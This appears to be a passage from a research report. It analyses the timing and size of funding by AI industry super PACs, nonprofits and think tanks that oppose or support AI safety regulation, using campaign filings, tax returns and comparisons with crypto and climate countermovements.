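Leading the Future became much more cautious in the general election. It had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and around $10 million by the end, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was about $5 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost.

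AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future's network spent $37.3 million of that, a little under half. Not all of the federal election money therefore went toward supporting less regulation, although Leading the Future had more in reserve, ending the campaign with just over $20 million.

Half of the network's spending supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and 22 percent opposed Bores. Some of the supportive spending had little to do with AI safety. Building the Future, a committee that the network added late in the campaign, spent $2.5 million backing candidates who favored data centers. Counting the whole $37.3 million as opposition to AI safety would overstate that opposition, as would counting every AI lobbyist.

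### Why August 2025, apart from safety's gains

Election campaigns attract money whatever safety advocates are doing, and August 2025 was a practical time to start raising it for the November 2026 midterms. Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, in the second half of 2025. The couple gave the same amount to Leading the Future. Because MAGA Inc. wasn't set up to fight AI bills, the donation suggests that Brockman wanted influence in Washington for more than one reason.

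The election calendar doesn't explain why nothing similar happened for the 2024 elections, though. Biden signed his order a year before the presidential vote, leaving plenty of time to organize. By 2025, the AI industry had grown much richer, the states had become more active, and another industry had shown how to use super PACs.

Fairshake, a network of cryptocurrency super PACs, spent heavily on the 2024 elections, punishing candidates who wanted strict rules for the industry and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. When Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, lost his seat that November, Fairshake claimed credit. Leading the Future's founders openly copied the model, including the separate arms for each party, and the two networks share a strategist. Moore (2025) described the resemblance in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* as soon as Leading the Future launched.

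Fairshake's apparent success in November 2024 helps explain the timing, because the 2026 elections were the first that AI investors could enter knowing its results. This explanation would fit the timing even if safety advocates had achieved nothing in 2025.

Crypto is also a rough comparison group, because its companies faced regulation but no AI safety movement. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto super PACs spent $170 million on the 2026 midterms, more than twice as much as pro-AI super PACs. An industry that wants friendly rules can therefore build a huge election fund without facing a safety movement. This doesn't show that AI investors would have built theirs without the AI safety movement, since crypto companies were also fighting rules they disliked.

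Fairshake's reported record also deserves some skepticism. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 91 percent of its 2024 races, but White explains that it spread small sums over races its candidates were going to win anyway. In 2026 its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. How successful Fairshake looked to AI investors in early 2025 is what matters for the question of when opponents organized.

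Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) dates the industry's heavy political spending from late 2024, when companies began donating to Trump's inauguration. Safety advocates had just lost SB 1047 to Newsom's veto and were about to lose Biden's executive order. The timing fits an industry courting new allies in office better than one responding to a defeat. The study also counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors for the 2026 midterms, but that total includes money from Anthropic, so it doesn't measure the opposition's spending.

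### What the donors said before 2025

Andreessen Horowitz announced its move into election spending on December 14, 2023, 20 months before Leading the Future registered and eight weeks before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) wrote that the firm would "for the first time" support candidates who shared its views on technology.

The post also came 45 days after Biden signed his executive order, and one phrase suggests a connection. Horowitz wanted AI to obey the law "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D, and other misguided ideas". FLOPs are arithmetic operations, and Biden's order used them to set its reporting threshold. Few people outside the field had reason to object to regulating FLOPs before the order.

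This is some of the best evidence that a policy gain for AI safety contributed to organized opposition, but the post also complains about the rules for crypto and biology, and it never mentions Biden's order by name. Andreessen Horowitz had registered to lobby on AI by early 2023, so the order could at most have widened the firm's opposition.

Tech Policy Press questioned at the time whether the announcement was new, because Andreessen had been donating to politicians for years. The new part was the firm's promise to support candidates on the single issue of technology.

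By July 2024 the founders sounded more alarmed. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups. They published it on July 5, while the California Assembly was considering SB 1047. Four days earlier, Wiener had written to their firm about its criticism of the bill. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the bill, though a presidential campaign was also under way.

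Statements like these are evidence of motive, but they are also publicity. Investors gain more sympathy by defending small startups than by defending their own investments, and "misguided" regulation is easier to attack than a specific safety test. Donors also have a reason to exaggerate how much they will spend. White argues that much of these super PACs' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and lawmakers would fear an announced $125 million more than $51 million in the bank.

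Spending and private remarks are better evidence than public statements. The network's priorities are clearer from the $8.2 million spent against Bores than from its statements about jobs and competition with China. In a message to OpenAI's staff that wasn't meant for publication, Brockman said he felt terrible that Leading the Future had become such a distraction for people at the company. He had already said in an interview that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions, so a large donor's money is an imperfect guide to what the donor wants.

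It is an even poorer guide to what the donor's employer wants. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC and that Brockman's support is personal. This is consistent with the filings, which list the gifts under the couple's own names. News articles that call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC claim more than the records show.

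### What the filings leave out

Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors. A nonprofit like this can run ads about a candidate's record on AI without reporting them to the FEC as election spending if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". It then only has to report its yearly total to the tax authorities. Build American AI has paid social media influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat, according to press reports cited in the Campaign Legal Center's complaint.

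Undisclosed gifts make it harder to tell when opposition began, because their dates are missing too. If a donor gave to a nonprofit in the spring of 2025 and to a super PAC in the autumn, the public record would show only the autumn gift, and the opposition would seem to have started after the RAISE Act passed. The same problem arises with Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks that planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda, and with Public First Action on the other side.

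Think Big and American Mission name their donors, but the Campaign Legal Center alleges that they are illegally hiding whom they pay. Its May 2026 complaint concerns two companies, Lantern Production Consultants and Summit Ridge Media Group. Both registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Think Big had paid Lantern 96.8 percent of the $6.7 million it had spent, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge 94.4 percent of its $4.4 million. Summit Ridge had no website, but the payments to it were supposedly for television ads, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees.

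By late October 2026, the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. The complaint argues that these companies only pass the money on, so the super PACs must name the firms that do the work. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that advertising firms may have wanted to keep quiet about working against AI regulation, and may also have worried about losing business from one party for helping the other.

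These companies hide who makes the ads, but the filings still show who pays for them, when the donors gave, and which candidates the super PAC chose. Hiding the vendors does make it harder to see how the campaign was organized. With their real names, a researcher could check whether the same consultants had worked for Fairshake, or whether any of them had been fighting the RAISE Act in Albany before Leading the Future existed.

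## Think-tank budgets and grants on both sides

Think tanks and advocacy groups write policy papers, train government staff and run publicity campaigns. Little of that work appears in lobbying reports or super PAC filings. Its overall cost appears in Form 990, the yearly tax return of US nonprofits. The form can show that a group existed and had money in a particular year, but much less about what the money was for. It gives only yearly totals, so it can't show whether a donation came before or after a bill.

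### What a Form 990 contains

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors of California's SB 1047, was founded in 2023. In 2024 it took in $3.58 million and spent $2.39 million, including $501,237 on outside lobbyists, according to tax return data republished by the website Siviq. The return mentions SB 1047 but doesn't give the cost of that campaign or separate state from federal lobbying fees. Donors' names, addresses and gifts are marked "RESTRICTED" in the public data.

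Nonprofits generally record donors of $5,000 or more on Schedule B, an attachment to Form 990, as the software company GrantPipe explains, but the public copy usually omits the names. Researchers can sometimes identify a donor from the donor's own return, because foundations and other nonprofits list the grants they make. Companies don't file Form 990, so if Meta or OpenAI gives money directly to an advocacy group, neither the company nor the group has to publish the gift.

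The smallest groups disclose almost nothing. According to the IRS's *Many tax-exempt organizations have until May 15 to file information returns*, those with average receipts of $50,000 or less can file a short electronic notice instead of a full return.

Even full returns appear late. They are due on the 15th day of the fifth month after a group's financial year ends, and any group can get six more months by asking, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's return for 2023 reached the IRS on November 15, 2024, after Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and the database Cause IQ posted the return's figures the following January.

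990 Online's *IRS E-filing Deadline* lists May 15, 2026, as the due date for 2025 returns from groups that use the calendar year, or November 16 with an extension. Many of these returns had therefore reached the IRS by early December 2026 but did not yet appear in public databases. A gift made in January 2025 could take almost two years to appear there.

### Brulle's count of climate money

Robert Brulle's 2014 study *Institutionalizing delay* is the best-known attempt to measure a countermovement from tax returns. It covered 91 US organizations that opposed action on climate change. Their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year from 2003 to 2010. Most of the money Brulle could trace came from conservative foundations and, increasingly, from Donors Trust, which passes on donations while keeping the donors anonymous.

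The *Guardian* reported the result under a headline about conservative groups spending up to $1 billion a year to fight climate action. *How a Talking Point Is Born* (2013), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objected that the total covered all of the groups' activities. The American Enterprise Institute, a large conservative think tank, had revenue of $28.8 million in 2009, but it worked mainly on subjects such as taxes, defense and health care, and had even published work in favor of climate action. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits, added that Brulle had measured income, not spending.

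These objections were largely right about the headline, and Brulle's next study addressed most of them. *Obstructing action* (Brulle, Hall and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 508 candidate organizations and kept 128. The researchers found 49,354 foundation grants to those groups from 2003 to 2018, worth $2.65 billion, but total contributions came to $9.77 billion. They couldn't identify the source of 74 percent of the money.

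To estimate how much went to climate and energy, they downloaded more than 615,000 documents from the groups' websites and sorted them by topic with a statistical model. They then multiplied each group's yearly spending by the share of its documents on climate or energy, much as Brulle had done with lobbying reports. The result was about $36 million a year, compared with average contributions of $616 million. Counting all the contributions as climate money would have made the total 17 times too large.

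A historian who used whole budgets to date the opposition would also have missed the decline in spending on climate. Contributions were almost the same in 2018 ($808 million) as in 2012 ($811 million), but estimated spending on climate peaked at $57 million in 2012 and then fell.

The method counts a blog post as much as a book-length report, and a document's topic doesn't show which side its author took. But websites usually date their documents, so for AI the same method, unlike a tax return, could show when an old think tank started writing about safety bills, perhaps to within a month.

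### The safety groups

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has been the main philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy funded AI policy expertise well before the policy gains of 2023. In 2019 it funded the launch of CSET, the technology policy center at Georgetown University. It also backed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 and pays for technology specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies.

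The groups that asked most directly for AI safety laws are younger. The table gives their income and spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

| Group | Formed | Income in 2023 | Spending in 2023 | Income in 2024 | Spending in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | $720,000 | $140,000 | $3.58 million | $2.39 million |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | $500,000 | $20,000 | $5.24 million | $2.59 million |

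Both groups existed before 2024 but did little. Their first-year income covers only part of a year, so the rise to 2024 looks steeper than it was. The rise also can't be tied to a particular moment in the fight over SB 1047, because Senator Wiener introduced the bill and Newsom vetoed it in the same calendar year.

A group's income can be a poor guide to its activity. The 2024 return for Americans for Responsible Innovation, as reproduced by Siviq, lists $3.1 million in grants and pledges that donors had not yet paid at the end of the year, so the group couldn't yet spend almost three-fifths of that year's income. Its spending included $467,500 for two lobbying firms and $118,000 for policy advice from DLA Piper. The group's president, Brad Carson, later helped lead the Public First election network. A sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, took in $4.63 million in 2024 and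 spent less than $1 million of it, according to Siviq.

The Center for AI Safety, the parent charity of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is larger and has done much besides policy work, including technical research. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* gives the charity's income as $10.2 million for the "2024 filing year". That may mean 2023, because Impala uses the same label for the 2023 income of Americans for Responsible Innovation, about $502,000. The year matters because Biden's executive order came in 2023 and SB 1047 in 2024.

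Impala also lists the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a related 501(c)(4) group, as the main supporter of Americans for Responsible Innovation, with $16.8 million in gifts. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported about $5.7 million in total income across 2023 and 2024. If Impala's figure is right, most of that money must have come after 2024.

Dates and topics in grant databases can also be unreliable. In July 2024, Cause IQ added to its site a $5.16 million grant from Good Ventures to the Center for AI Safety, but Good Ventures could have made the grant much earlier. Open Philanthropy listed a $10,000 grant for a conference on housing, energy and infrastructure under its program on risks from advanced AI. The sum is small, but a total for that program would include it as AI safety money.

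### American Edge and its money before ChatGPT

The American Edge Project, a 501(c)(4) group that promotes the American technology industry, is much richer than any of the safety groups' political arms. It formed in Virginia in December 2019, according to incorporation papers cited in ITPro's *Facebook reportedly spearheading political-advocacy group*. Its first tax return showed a single donation of $4 million. A Facebook spokesperson had told the *Washington Post* that the company was contributing, so the Tech Transparency Project inferred in *Working the Refs* that Facebook was the only funder. That inference is reasonable for the first year, but it doesn't establish who paid in later years.

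Grantable's *American Edge* has six years of figures from the group's returns. American Edge's financial year ends on October 31, and Biden signed his order on October 30, 2023, so the returns make it easy to compare the years before and after the order.

| Year ending October 31 | Income | Spending | AI events during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.0 million | $2.7 million | – |
| 2021 | $34.0 million | $21.6 million | – |
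| 2022 | $47.5 million | $46.8 million | Year ends a month before ChatGPT |
| 2023 | $31.9 million | $30.4 million | ChatGPT and GPT-4; Biden's order on the second-last day |
| 2024 | $24.1 million | $34.0 million | SB 1047, from introduction to veto |
| 2025 | $26.1 million | $28.2 million | RAISE Act passes, moratorium fails, Newsom signs SB 53 |

American Edge's income peaked before ChatGPT was released. The group was fighting proposed antitrust rules for large technology companies at the time, so AI safety can't explain the peak.

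In the year after Biden's order, American Edge's income fell by 24 percent while its spending rose by 12 percent, and it covered the gap mostly from savings. The drop in donations could be read as a loss of interest among its supporters, or the rise in spending as an escalation during the fight over SB 1047. The extra spending could have gone to AI, but 2024 was also a presidential election year, and the description of the group's mission in its tax return mentions American technology but not AI.

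American Edge's income rose by 8 percent the following year but remained 45 percent below its peak. This is fairly good evidence that donors did not respond to safety gains by giving the group large amounts of new money. The income figures don't show whether it moved existing money from antitrust to AI.

American Edge also gave little to other groups. In the year to October 2025 it made 14 grants totaling $160,000, less than 1 percent of its spending. Two years earlier, according to Cause IQ's *American Edge*, it had given $32,500 to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that has opposed regulation since the 1980s. The stated purpose was general support, so the grant can't be counted as money for AI policy.

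### Old think tanks with new AI programs

Opposition from established think tanks is even harder to date. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, had income of $5.15 million in 2024, and its tax returns go back to 2015. Its official category on ProPublica is public health, so a search by category would miss it. Not all of its AI work concerns safety rules. The Revolving Door Project, a critic of corporate influence, has collected examples that include recommendations on environmental permits for data centers and energy projects.

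More AI money is now reaching old institutions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced grants to study AI's effects on the economy and society. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists the American Enterprise Institute and the Tax Foundation among the recipients. The recipients also include the center-left Progressive Policy Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce catastrophic risks. A larger AI budget at any of these groups would be evidence that OpenAI wanted research, and perhaps goodwill, but it wouldn't show that the group had joined a campaign against AI safety.

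### Whose money came first

Critics of safety philanthropy often argue that wealthy donors had been placing sympathetic staff in government before most companies had an AI lobbyist, and that the industry organized in response. This reverses the usual account, in which rich companies overwhelm small nonprofits. The early grants to CSET and Horizon support the claim about donors, but they are much weaker evidence that the industry was reacting to them.

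Paying for staff is not a policy gain. If the staffing provoked opposition, opponents were first reacting to the safety movement's organization, as Zald and Useem's theory would predict, rather than to its policy successes of 2023 and 2024. Andreessen Horowitz had registered to lobby on AI by early 2023, but the staffing became a public controversy only that October, when the press reported on Horizon's fellows and their funding. The firm's partners may have known about the fellows sooner, but nothing in its registration suggests that the fellows were the reason it registered.

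The founding dates of the American Enterprise Institute (1938) and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (1984) don't show when either group took up AI safety, just as the National Rifle Association's founding date doesn't show when it took up gun control. Defenders of the safety groups can use these dates only to show that the other side has older organizations.

Even founding dates that are close together can falsely suggest that one group formed in response to another. Open Philanthropy's grant launched CSET in early 2019, and American Edge formed that December. American Edge's early campaigns were about antitrust, which CSET had nothing to do with, so the dates alone are poor evidence that the industry was responding to the arrival of safety money in Washington.

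The public records are skewed toward the critics' version. Open Philanthropy has published its grants, and related foundations have to list theirs in tax returns, but a technology company that funds a friendly nonprofit doesn't have to publish anything. Researchers can therefore trace safety money back to 2019 with some confidence, while the industry's early gifts become public only when a spokesperson or a leak confirms them. If Facebook had funded work against AI rules in 2018, the records might well not show it.

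Some donors also don't fit on either side. Coefficient Giving was an early supporter of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that aims to speed up scientific and industrial progress. One of the institute's papers explains how to build gigawatt-scale AI computing clusters quickly in the United States. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired the institute's co-founder, Caleb Watney, to oversee its work on US AI policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). If each donor were assigned to one camp, the institute would count as a safety group because of who funded it or as an opponent because it wants more data centers, and neither label would be much use.

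### Why a new group is better evidence than a bigger budget

A think tank's total budget can be a misleading guide to its spending on AI. Suppose a think tank spends $30 million a year and devotes 1 percent of its publications to AI in 2022 and 10 percent in 2024. By the method of Brulle and colleagues, its AI spending has risen from $300,000 to $3 million, but the total spending on its tax returns hasn't changed. If it had instead kept AI at 1 percent and raised its budget to $40 million, its returns would show growth of a third, although its AI spending had risen by only $100,000.

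A group founded to work on AI policy avoids most of this problem, because nearly all its spending concerns AI. Its formation also marks a decision to do something its founders weren't already doing through an existing organization. If safety gains provoked opposition, new groups of this kind should appear soon after those gains.

A researcher should date a new group by when it formed, because the date the IRS approved its tax-exempt status could make the group appear to have reacted to events that happened after it began. A new group generally has 27 months to apply for tax-exempt status that reaches back to its founding, according to the IRS (2018). A group that formed in August 2023, before Biden's order, could have applied as late as November 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53.

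The Abundance Institute in Utah is among the more plausible examples on the opposing side. It was publicly active by early 2024, within months of Biden's order, and in a 2025 comment it applauded the Trump administration's wish to enhance American "AI dominance". But the institute covers emerging technologies in general, and it may have begun raising money before the order. Its founder, Christopher Koopman, had also helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University, in 2018, according to the University of Utah. The institute's founding is still better evidence of a reaction than another $5 million at an old think tank would be, though it partly continued work Koopman was already doing.

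Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, is a clearer case because it focuses entirely on AI. It emerged alongside a super PAC in 2025, after several gains for AI safety and three years of booming AI investment. Its timing is consistent with a reaction to those gains, but also with ordinary growth as the industry expanded.

Not every new AI group opposes AI safety, either. Former Obama and Biden administration officials launched the American Innovation Policy Forum in 2026 to define a center-left position on AI, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). A simple count of new AI policy groups would include both this forum and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

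A better test would list every US nonprofit formed for AI work since 2019 and sort them by whether they oppose safety rules, support them, or do something unrelated, such as teaching schoolchildren about AI. Growth in the unrelated groups would give a baseline for the AI boom alone. If the number of opposing groups rose faster than that baseline in the year after Biden's order or the introduction of SB 1047, the boom would be a poor explanation for the increase. The two opposing groups here are too few to show whether that happened.
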